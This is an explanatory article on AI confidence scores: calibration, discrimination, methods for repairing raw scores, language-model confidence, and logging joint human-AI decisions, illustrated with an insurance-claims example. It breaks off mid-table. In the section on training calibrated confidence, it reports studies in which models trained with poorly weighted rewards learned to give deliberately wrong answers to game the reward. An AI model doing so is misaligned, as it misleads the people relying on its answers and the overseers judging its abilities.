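# Confidence scores and past-accuracy feedback in human-AI decisions

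## What a confidence figure tells a decision-maker

A confidence score is an AI system's estimate of the probability that a particular piece of advice is right. Many classifiers produce such scores as a by-product of making a prediction, and a language model will state one if asked. The score is meant to help the person receiving the advice decide whether to follow or overrule it, but experiments on whether it does have given mixed results.

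For example, a claims reviewer at an insurance company has to decide whether each claim is valid. She reads a claim for water damage and enters "valid" as her first judgment. Her screen shows the AI's answer, "not valid, 80%", only after she has entered her own. She can then keep her answer or switch. Some weeks later, an investigation establishes whether the claim was valid, and therefore whether her final decision was right.

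The figure on her screen could mean at least four things:

- The model's own probability that its answer to this claim is right. This is a confidence score in the strict sense, and it can differ from claim to claim.
- The system's overall accuracy, meaning the share of all test claims it got right, say 800 of 1,000. A figure of this kind is a stated accuracy, and it is the same on every claim.
- Its accuracy on similar claims, say 40 right out of 50 earlier water-damage claims of about this size.
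- The past accuracy of reviewer and AI together, say 80 right out of 100 final decisions, including those where she overruled the advice. This is team accuracy, and computing it takes a log of past joint decisions.

These figures can differ widely for the same system. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) trained a skin cancer classifier that was right on 97% of its training images, 83% of the validation images and 80% of the 15 test images in their experiment. Within those 15, it got 10 of 12 harmless moles and 2 of 3 cancers right, so "accuracy on similar cases" would be 83% or 67% depending on which cases count as similar. The set of similar past cases is called the reference class. According to *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, pooling many cases makes a statistic steadier but can hide differences between kinds of case, while splitting them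 up can leave too few in each group.

Designers sometimes merge two of the readings on purpose. In the experiment reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), the screen showed people how many times out of 10 the model was correct on individuals similar to the one they were judging. The number was the model's probability, rounded, not a count of similar individuals. The researchers had checked that the model's probabilities matched real outcome rates well, so the wording was fair.

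### Accuracy and reliance

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it depends heavily on the mix of cases. *Forecast verification* gives a made-up year of daily rain forecasts in which the forecaster is right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. Someone who forecast "dry" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71%, without knowing anything about the weather.

Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 claims, the reviewer working alone is right on 75, and their mistakes are independent. Both are then right on 60 claims, only the AI on 20, only the reviewer on 15, and neither on 5. If the claims are yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the reviewer has to choose between her answer and the AI's on only 35 claims.

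Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. If she switches to the AI's answer on 6 of the 15 claims where only she was right, those 6 are over-reliance. If she rejects the AI's answer on 8 of the 20 claims where only the AI was right, those 8 are under-reliance. She finishes with 60 + 9 + 12 = 81 right decisions, but would have had 95 if she had always chosen correctly between her answer and the AI's. On the 5 claims where both were wrong, she also ends up with the AI's wrong answer, but nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that this is true whenever the first judgment and the advice agree, and measures reliance only where they differ.

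In the same counts, the AI's 80% confidence figure is too high for the claims on which she disagrees with it. The AI is right on 20 of those 35 claims, or 57%, because her contrary judgment is also evidence, which the 80% figure doesn't reflect. Switching to the AI's answer is still the better bet here, but by a smaller margin than 80% would imply.

### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies: of 200 pieces of advice that carry 80%, about 160 prove right. Discrimination is how well scores separate right advice from wrong advice, whatever level they sit at. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no sorting at all, and 1 means every right answer outscores every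 wrong one. (Machine learning papers often report another AUC, for separating "yes" cases from "no" cases, and the two are easy to confuse.)

A system can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose the AI gives all 100 claims a confidence of 80% and is right about 80 of them. The score doesn't help the reviewer pick out the 20 claims she should reject. She learns from it only that the AI is a little more accurate than she is on average, and once she knows that, the figure is of no further use. Meteorologists say that a forecast that repeats the long-run frequency of rain every day has no resolution, meaning that it doesn't separate days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

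The table compares this system with two others. All three are right on the same 80 claims. The reviewer is right on 75% of claims at every score level. She treats each score as the chance that the AI is right, so she follows the AI when its score is above 75% and otherwise keeps her own answer.

| Scores on the 100 claims | AI right | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
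| 80% on all | 80 of 100 | yes | 0.50 | 0.160 | 80 |
| 90% on 60 claims, 65% on 40 | 54 of 60, 26 of 40 | yes | 0.69 | 0.145 | 84 |
| 99% on 60 claims, 90% on 40 | 54 of 60, 26 of 40 | no | 0.69 | 0.175 | 80 |

With scores of 90% and 65%, she follows the AI on 60 claims and gets 54 right, then uses her own judgment on the other 40 and gets 30 right. Her total of 84 is higher than she or the AI could reach alone. With the inflated scores, she follows the AI on every claim and does no better than the AI alone, even though those scores sort the claims just as well.

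The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between score and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It equals miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, and here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. The calibrated and inflated pairs of scores both have a resolution of 0.015, but the inflated pair also has a miscalibration of 0.030. Its Brier score is therefore worse than that of a constant 80%, which does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

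However, the inflated scores are easier to correct than the constant 80%. In a short note on forecast verification, Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can always restore reliability, the meteorologists' term for calibration, but cannot improve resolution. Relabeling 99% as 90% and 90% as 65% turns the third system into the second, while relabeling a constant 80% only produces a different constant.

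### When a score can improve the decision

To be useful, the score has to vary with correctness. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculated how much this helps, using a rule much like the reviewer's. The person should keep their own answer when the AI's score is below a switch-point and take the AI's answer when it is above. The switch-point is the score at which the AI is as likely to be right as the person. Team accuracy is then the person's accuracy on the cases below the switch-point plus the AI's accuracy on the cases above it, each weighted by its share of cases. For the reviewer that is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.84. In their model, if the person's accuracy is constant, team accuracy depends only on that accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and the distance between the AI's scores for right and wrong answers relative to their spread.

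They then tested the prediction on 110 people recruited online. Each watched 100 three-second animations of colored dots, judged which of four colors was most common, saw an AI's answer with its confidence, and could then revise their own. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in discrimination. As the AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 69%, 73% and 78%. A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, about as often as the participants on their own, but had an AUC of 0.99, and the people it advised also reached 78%. A less accurate AI can therefore help people more if its confidence scores show where it fails. The conditions were favorable, however, because the researchers set the AUC themselves and participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how well the scores separated right answers from wrong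 ones.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that the discrimination of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an AUC of about 0.81 on a mixed benchmark. On the three sets of items that asked whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively, the AUC fell to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. Part of the 0.81 may also come from pooling different subjects. If a model's confidence is high on easy subjects and low on hard ones, the pooled AUC looks good even if confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones within a subject. A reviewer who handles only one type of claim would see little of that benefit.

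The reader must also interpret the score roughly as its makers intended. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on the AI more when shown any accuracy figure, even 50% on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance. Such people respond to the presence of a number rather than its size. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes two traits, the ability to tell right advice from wrong and the general readiness to take advice, and what people gain from advice depends on both. A good score should improve the ability. If it increases only the readiness, people will follow more wrong advice as well as more right advice. Taking scores at face value is not always best in practice, though. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which overstated confidence improved people's final accuracy.

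To be useful, a score must also sometimes change what the reader does. If every score falls between 80% and 95%, a reviewer who is right 75% of the time should follow the AI on every claim, however well the scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers show that someone who can only guess should also always defer, so only the AI's accuracy matters. The meteorologist Allan Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" (quoted in Palmer and Richardson's 2014 article, *Decisions, decisions…!*). Their value comes from the decisions they influence. The standard example of an accurate forecast without value is one of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

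The confidence score at which a decision-maker should act depends on costs. Say an investigation costs $150 and always catches an invalid claim that would otherwise lose the company $1,000. Investigating saves money on average when the chance that the claim is invalid exceeds 150/1,000, or 15%. Suppose the AI labels two claims valid, one with 80% confidence and the other with 90%. If those scores are calibrated, the first claim has a 20% chance of being invalid and is worth investigating, while the second has a 10% chance and is not. The decision depends on the level of the score as well as on how it ranks the claims, which is a practical reason to want calibration.

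None of this lets a team beat its better member unless the two make mistakes on different cases. Suppose the reviewer is still right on 75 of 100 claims, but the 40 claims that are hard for the AI are now hard for her too. She gets 51 of the 60 easier claims right and 24 of the 40 harder ones. The AI gets 26 of those 40 right, so overruling it on all of them would now mean two fewer correct decisions. The AI's confidence scores are as good as before, but unless she can tell from her own certainty which claims she has right, the best she can do is follow the AI on every claim and get 80 right.

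In a study by Zhang and colleagues, participants predicted from census profiles whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. Seeing confidence scores led them to switch to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. This was probably because the cases on which the AI was unsure were also hard for people, who did worse than the AI at every level of its confidence. The experiment could also easily have missed a small gain, since it had only nine people in each of eight conditions.

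Xu and colleagues found that the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect choice between the two could have added only about nine points to the AI's 68.9% accuracy. A rule that chose by comparing confidence levels, without a person reading the score, reached 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance. Its participants were also not experts in the subjects they judged, and specialists might be right more often where the model fails.

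### Where the idea comes from

Much of this vocabulary comes from weather forecasting. Historians long credited W. E. Cooke (1906) with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts, though *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) reports that parts of the reasoning have since been found in other work. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, after whom the Brier score is named, discussed how to grade such forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wrote that meteorologists had argued over verification for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. In 1965 the National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public across the United States. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, no other field had such large sets of probability forecasts that people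 had evaluated in detail.

Psychologists ask the same questions about human confidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites studies ranging from perceptual judgments to a multiyear geopolitical forecasting competition. Researchers in this field call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity".

The concern about reliance comes from research on trust in automation, which found that some people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, while others defer to one too readily. Researchers therefore aimed to calibrate trust rather than raise it. A high accuracy figure can make people trust a system more on every case, including the ones it gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried to calibrate trust in each individual prediction.

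## From a model's raw score to a calibrated probability

A classifier that sorts claims into valid and not valid ends its calculation with a single number, the logit, which can be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. A fixed formula, the sigmoid, squeezes that number into the range between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes 0.50. A logit of 2.94 becomes 0.95, which the software reports as a 95% probability that the claim is valid. If the output is 0.05, the advice is "not valid, 95%". With more than two answers, each has its own logit, and a similar formula, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. The output looks like a probability whatever the model has learned, and neither formula involves comparing it with how often such claims turn out to be valid.

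Training doesn't guarantee that a classifier's scores match its accuracy. Most classifiers learn by minimizing log loss, which for each training case is −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Once a network gets nearly every training case right, it can still lower the loss by making its logits larger. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that case from 0.051 to 0.010. These high scores match the network's accuracy on the training cases but are too high for new cases, where it makes more mistakes.

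Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in image classifiers. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network and 4.9 points for a five-layer network of older design. Late in one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27%, but the log loss, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, got worse. The researchers linked the problem to larger networks and weaker safeguards against overfitting, but did not claim to have proved the cause.

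### Repairing the score after training

Designers usually keep the model unchanged and add a small step that converts its raw score into a better calibrated one. They fit this step on a calibration set, which consists of past cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. Methods differ in the shape of the correction they allow.

Histogram binning is the simplest calibration method. It sorts past cases into bins by raw score and gives each new case the observed frequency of the outcome in its bin. If 100 past claims scored between 90% and 100% and 80 of them were valid, a new claim in that range gets 80%. The method assumes only that cases in the same bin can share one probability, but it needs a lot of data because each bin's estimate is based only on the cases in that bin. A share near 80% has a standard error of 8 points if it comes from 25 cases and 4 points if it comes from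 100. With 100 cases per bin, ten bins require 1,000 past claims. Binning also ignores differences within a bin, so claims scored at 91% and 99% get the same probability, and it can assign very different probabilities to claims scored at 89.9% and 90.1% because they fall in different bins.

Isotonic regression uses the data to set the bins. It assumes only that the corrected score should never fall as the raw score rises. The standard algorithm starts with each past case as its own bin, in order of raw score, and merges neighboring bins whenever the higher-scored one has the lower frequency. Suppose five past claims scored 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and only the second, fourth and fifth were valid. The frequencies start as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third is lower than the second, so the two merge, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. A new claim with a raw score of 0.95 would get 100%, based on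 two past claims. With plenty of data, isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* notes that it overfits more easily than Platt scaling. *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (2020) adds that the fitted function can jump.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

q = σ(a·z + b)

Here a stretches or shrinks the logits and b shifts them up or down. The fitting procedure picks the values that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Every past case helps determine both numbers, so the method needs far fewer cases than binning. According to *Meta-Cal* (2021), the method assumes that the scores within each class follow a bell curve, and the formula is exact only if the two curves are equally wide. Many classifiers don't meet that condition, and if the distortion has some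 other shape, two parameters can't correct it. Designers can also misapply the method by feeding it probabilities instead of logits. Then no choice of a and b leaves good scores unchanged, so the method can damage an already calibrated model. If the software reports only a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers the logit.

Temperature scaling keeps only the stretching. It divides the logit by one number, the temperature T:

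q = σ(z / T)

A raw score of 0.95 has a logit of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A temperature of 2 halves this to 1.47, which converts back to a probability of σ(1.47), or about 0.81. The odds change from 19 to 1 to the square root of 19, or about 4.4, to 1. A raw score of 0.05 becomes 0.19, and a score of 0.50 doesn't change. Because all the logits shrink by the same factor, the top answer stays the same, so temperature scaling never changes the advice or the system's accuracy. It has only one parameter to fit, so it needs the least data, but it makes the strongest assumption, that a single factor suits every answer. If the system is overconfident when it answers "valid" and about right when it answers "not valid", any temperature that improves one makes the other worse.

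Beta calibration can treat the two ends differently. Its formula, as *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) gives it, has three parameters:

q = σ(a·ln p + b·ln(1 − p) + c)

When b = −a, the method reduces to Platt scaling. With a = 1, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a raw 0.95 becomes 0.81, as it did at temperature 2, but a raw 0.05 stays at 0.05. These settings therefore lower the confidence of "valid" answers and leave confident "not valid" answers unchanged. The method assumes that scores in each class follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that suits probabilities better than bell curves do. Fitting the third parameter takes somewhat more data, and with too little, the method can fit chance patterns in the sample. The correction can also change the advice. With the same settings, a claim at 55% valid drops to 45%, so the screen would now show "not valid".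 Platt scaling with a nonzero b and the binning methods can also change the advice.

### Measuring the error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence score, takes the gap between the average score and the share right in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − average score|

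Suppose a system has given 200 pieces of advice at two levels of confidence.

| Score | Cases | Right | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.075. It would also be 0.075 if one wide bin held all 200 cases, because the average score would be 77.5% and the share right 70%. But suppose 75 of the cases scored 60% had been right instead of 60. With separate bins, the scores are 15 points too low in one bin and 15 points too high in the other, so the ECE is 0.15. With a single bin, the same answers and scores give an ECE of zero, because the average score and the share right are both 77.5%.

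Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds few cases and its accuracy varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated system scores five cases at 80% each, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by 13 points on average. ECE ignores the direction of these differences, so they add up instead of canceling. An ECE from a small test therefore tends to overstate the true calibration error.

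The Brier score, the mean squared gap between score and outcome, needs no bins. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest probability gets the best expected result. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the system reports q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p.

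For the 200 cases in the table, the two measures disagree about which repair is better:

| Scores shown | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60%, unrepaired | 0.075 | 0.211 |
| 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.200 |
| 70% on every case | 0 | 0.210 |

The useful repair and a constant 70% have the same ECE but different Brier scores. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so one model can score better than another just by getting more answers right. It therefore works best for comparing confidence scores attached to the same answers, as when a designer is choosing a repair.

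### Which repair works best

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling hard to beat. It cut the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible method, raised the ECE to 25.5%. With 100 categories, it has 10,100 parameters, and the researchers had 5,000 images to fit them on.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, covering nearly 2,000 pairings of a model with a dataset, and judged each repair by how much it improved the Brier score. On yes-or-no questions, the best methods overall were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and a close relative called quadratic scaling. Binning methods often made the scores worse, even though they looked good on ECE. For older kinds of model on tabular data, no repair consistently beat the raw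 scores, while for image classifiers most repairs helped. A designer should therefore check whether a model's scores need repair before applying one. The comparison did not include language models.

Small tests cannot show which calibration method is best. For their skin cancer experiment, Cao and colleagues tried several methods and measured the results on 50 images, grouped into ten bins. They also recorded the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin.

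| Repair | ECE | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Beta calibration | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Platt scaling | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.10 | 0.25 |

They chose beta calibration after considering both columns. But the bins held an average of five images each, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. They also chose the method using the same 50 images from which they drew the 15 for their experiment, so its figures probably overstate its performance a little.

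### Confidence scores from language models

A language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each one given the text so far. It has no logit for whether its answer is right, but multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of generating the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.65. Longer answers get lower products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.87.

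Both figures describe how likely the model is to produce that wording. A correct answer that can be phrased in many ways can have a low probability in each phrasing. If a model reasons in writing before it answers and has already written "so the answer is C", the probability of the token "C" is close to 1 whether or not C is correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to compare token probabilities with correctness but found that this bias interfered with the comparison. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

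Repeated sampling produces a raw score without logits. The designer asks the model the same question ten times, and if eight answers agree, the raw score is 80%. This takes ten times as much computation, and for free text someone has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. The score also reflects consistency more than truth, since a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times. The designer therefore has to check agreement against outcomes, as with logits.

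The easiest method is to ask the model for a number. Anyone can do this with any model, and chat users see no other kind of score, though they also interpret a model's hedging or declining to answer. The numbers are coarse and depend on how the question is phrased. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

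Stated and token-based scores can differ in quality. In the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare the two, the stated figures were slightly better calibrated and the token probabilities were higher. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, right or wrong, while their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better. A designer with access to both scores might use token probabilities to tell right answers from wrong ones and then calibrate those probabilities.

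### How well calibrated current models are

Recent measurements mostly show that models' stated confidence is too high, by amounts that vary widely with the task. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. In a question-answering test reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were correct.

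The largest gap between stated probability and actual success comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. Removing problems that were unclear or already solved left 87. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model resolved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by giving every problem 10%. Its probabilities still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the scores to decide what to try first, though the AUC is uncertain with only nine successes.

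This was a severe test. The model forecast its success before starting work, which is harder than rating a finished answer. It also picked the problems using its own estimates, and a list chosen that way will contain many problems whose difficulty the model underestimated.

Whether models are overconfident or underconfident depends on how hard the question is. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, and to say how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years of the correct age. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true figure about 10%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true figure 92%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that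 confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it stays too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Reasoning models' confidence followed the true probabilities much more closely than chat models' did, with an average correlation of 0.94 against 0.48.

Newer models are not reliably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, had the worst score, at 0.367.

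A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, but got only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If the volunteer had stated 70.5% confidence on every question, the score would have been 0.208, so varying the confidence improved it by 0.103. For Gemini, the constant-confidence score is 0.143 and the improvement is 0.040. By this measure, the volunteer was better than the model at judging which answers to trust, although one person is a small sample.

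A buyer usually can't look these figures up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some, which showed that the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, had made calibration worse.

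### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer at 99% confidence costs no more than one at 20%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

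where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the model does best by stating q = p. It then earns p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 40% chance earns 0.16 on average when the model says 40%, and −0.09 when it says 90%.

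The relative weight of the correctness reward and the Brier penalty matters. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer with 40% confidence would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards create this incentive. Any weight on the Brier penalty up to 1 avoids it. At a weight of 2, the honest 40% answer scores −0.08, and the deliberate mistake again scores higher. Log loss creates the incentive at any weight, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. They report that models trained with unsafe rewards learned to give deliberately wrong answers on some questions in practical datasets.

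Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ordinary training produced 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, the same ECE the model would have if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. The new reward produced nearly the same accuracy, 62.1%, but an ECE of 0.03. It also improved discrimination, raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.69.

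### What breaks a calibrated score

All these methods learn from one collection of cases, and they work on new cases only to the extent that those resemble the old ones. When Damani and colleagues tested their model on six other sets of questions, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. They had also trained a separate model to estimate whether the first one's answers were right, a more elaborate version of an after-the-fact repair, and its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Both still did better than the ordinarily trained model, whose ECE was 0.46, but their confidence differed from their actual accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average.

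A change in how common each outcome is can do similar damage, even when individual cases look the same as before. Suppose 90% of claims were valid when the insurer calibrated its classifier, and a particular claim scores 80% valid. The odds for that claim are 4 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for the average claim, so its details multiply the odds by 4/9. Now fraud increases and only 70% of claims are valid. Multiplying the new average odds of 7 to 3 by the same 4/9 gives the claim a 51% probability of being valid, but the screen still shows 80%. The ranking of claims is unaffected, and lowering every logit by 1.35 would fix the scores, but someone has to notice the change first.

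Refitting the correction on recent cases is the obvious defense against changes in the data. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* compares fitting the correction once, refitting it over a moving window, and updating it continuously. A short window reacts faster but contains fewer cases, so its estimates are noisier. In a field like insurance, where outcomes arrive weeks after the decision, the newest cases can't be used for refitting yet.

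The model can change as well. A supplier may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and a correction fitted to one version's outputs may not suit the next. Settings can also affect the accuracy of a model's probabilities. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard level.

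A score can also be wrong for particular groups from the start without showing it in the average. Suppose the insurer's system gives 80% confidence on 50 water-damage claims and 50 theft claims. It is right on 45 of the first and 35 of the second. Overall that is 80 out of 100, and the ECE is zero. A reviewer who handles only theft sees 80% on her screen and gets advice that is right 70% of the time. If theft claims later make up 80 of every 100, the overall figure drops to 74%, although the system is performing exactly as before on each type. The overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones that Michael and colleagues found would partly cancel in the same way. Checking calibration separately for each type of case exposes the problem, provided each type has enough cases. (Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that scores be calibrated within many overlapping groups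 at once.)

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction shows a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a percentage, and guarantees that the set contains the truth in at least, say, 90% of cases. The designer takes past cases with known outcomes and records how badly the model's scores fitted the correct answer in each, for instance as 1 minus the score of that answer. With 99 past cases, the 90th smallest of these values becomes the cutoff, and the set for a new case includes every answer whose value is no higher. The guarantee holds even if the raw scores are poorly calibrated, but it requires that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and it applies to the average over cases, not to each individual case. For example, if the set contains both "valid" and "not valid" for 40 of 100 claims and only one answer for the other 60, the 40 double sets can't be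 wrong. If the sets contain the truth for 90 of the 100 claims, all ten misses are therefore among the single answers. A reviewer who reads each single answer as 90% certain would be overconfident, because only 50 of the 60, or 83%, are correct.

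## Building a record of past joint decisions

A designer can calibrate a model using only its past scores and the true outcomes. To measure how much the model's advice adds to one person's judgment, an organization also needs to know what she would have decided without that advice. The organization therefore has to keep a joint record, which logs her initial judgment, the AI's advice, her final decision and the true outcome.

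### What each entry must hold

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a method for estimating whose opinion to trust in each case. It uses the features of the case, each team member's opinion and the team's joint opinion, and learns from the outcome. An insurer would want to log a little more than these inputs and the outcome.

| Item | Why the insurer needs it |
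|---|---|
| The claim file as it stood that day | To find similar claims later, and to run a new model on old claims |
| The reviewer's name, first judgment and confidence | To measure how accurate she is without advice |
| The AI's answer, raw score and displayed score | To refit the calibration (raw score) and to study her reactions (displayed score) |
| The versions of the model and the calibration step | To keep entries from different systems apart |
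| The final decision | To measure reliance and team accuracy |
| The verified outcome, its date, and why someone checked this claim | To grade everyone, and to correct for uneven checking |

The reviewer has to enter her first judgment before the advice appears, because the advice can change it. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, cite research on anchoring, the tendency to explore fewer alternatives after seeing an answer. If the reviewer reads "not valid, 80%" and then enters "not valid", nobody can tell whether she would have reached that answer alone.

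This order is used for measurement, since people can also decide well when they see the advice at once. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had 132 people name the objects in distorted photographs, with the AI's answer and confidence on screen from the start. People did better with advice than without it, even when the AI was less accurate than they were. To measure unaided accuracy, the researchers turned the advice off for 64 of each person's 256 images. This gives a good average, but it doesn't show what a person would have answered without advice on an image where the advice was on.

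Asking people for a first judgment before they see the AI's advice takes time and may make them stick to their own answers. The team accuracy recorded in such a log might therefore differ if the screen showed the advice immediately. An insurer that finds the extra step too slow could ask for first judgments on only a random sample of claims.

Recording the reviewer's own confidence takes one more click, and its usefulness depends on the task. Ma and colleagues found in a small study that people's confidence had no reliable relation to their accuracy when they guessed incomes from census profiles. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), people rated their confidence in naming photographed objects as low, medium or high, and their accuracy varied systematically with the rating. The difference may be due to practice, since most people have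 recognized things like dogs and boats all their lives but have rarely had to guess incomes.

### A log of 400 cases

Suppose the insurer has a log of 400 claims with verified outcomes. The reviewer's first judgment matched the AI's answer on 280 of them, and she kept that answer. The two answers differed on the other 120. She switched to the AI's answer on 70 and kept her own on 50.

| | Claims | AI right | First judgment right | Final decision right |
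|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 280 | 252 | 252 | 252 |
| Disagreed, she switched | 70 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Disagreed, she held firm | 50 | 22 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 400 | 324 | 300 | 330 |

The AI was right on 50 + 22 = 72 of the disagreements and the reviewer on the other 48. With more than two possible answers, both could be wrong, so the two counts could add up to less than 120.

Several different percentages come out of this table, and each answers a different question.

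| Question | Count | Figure |
|---|---|---|
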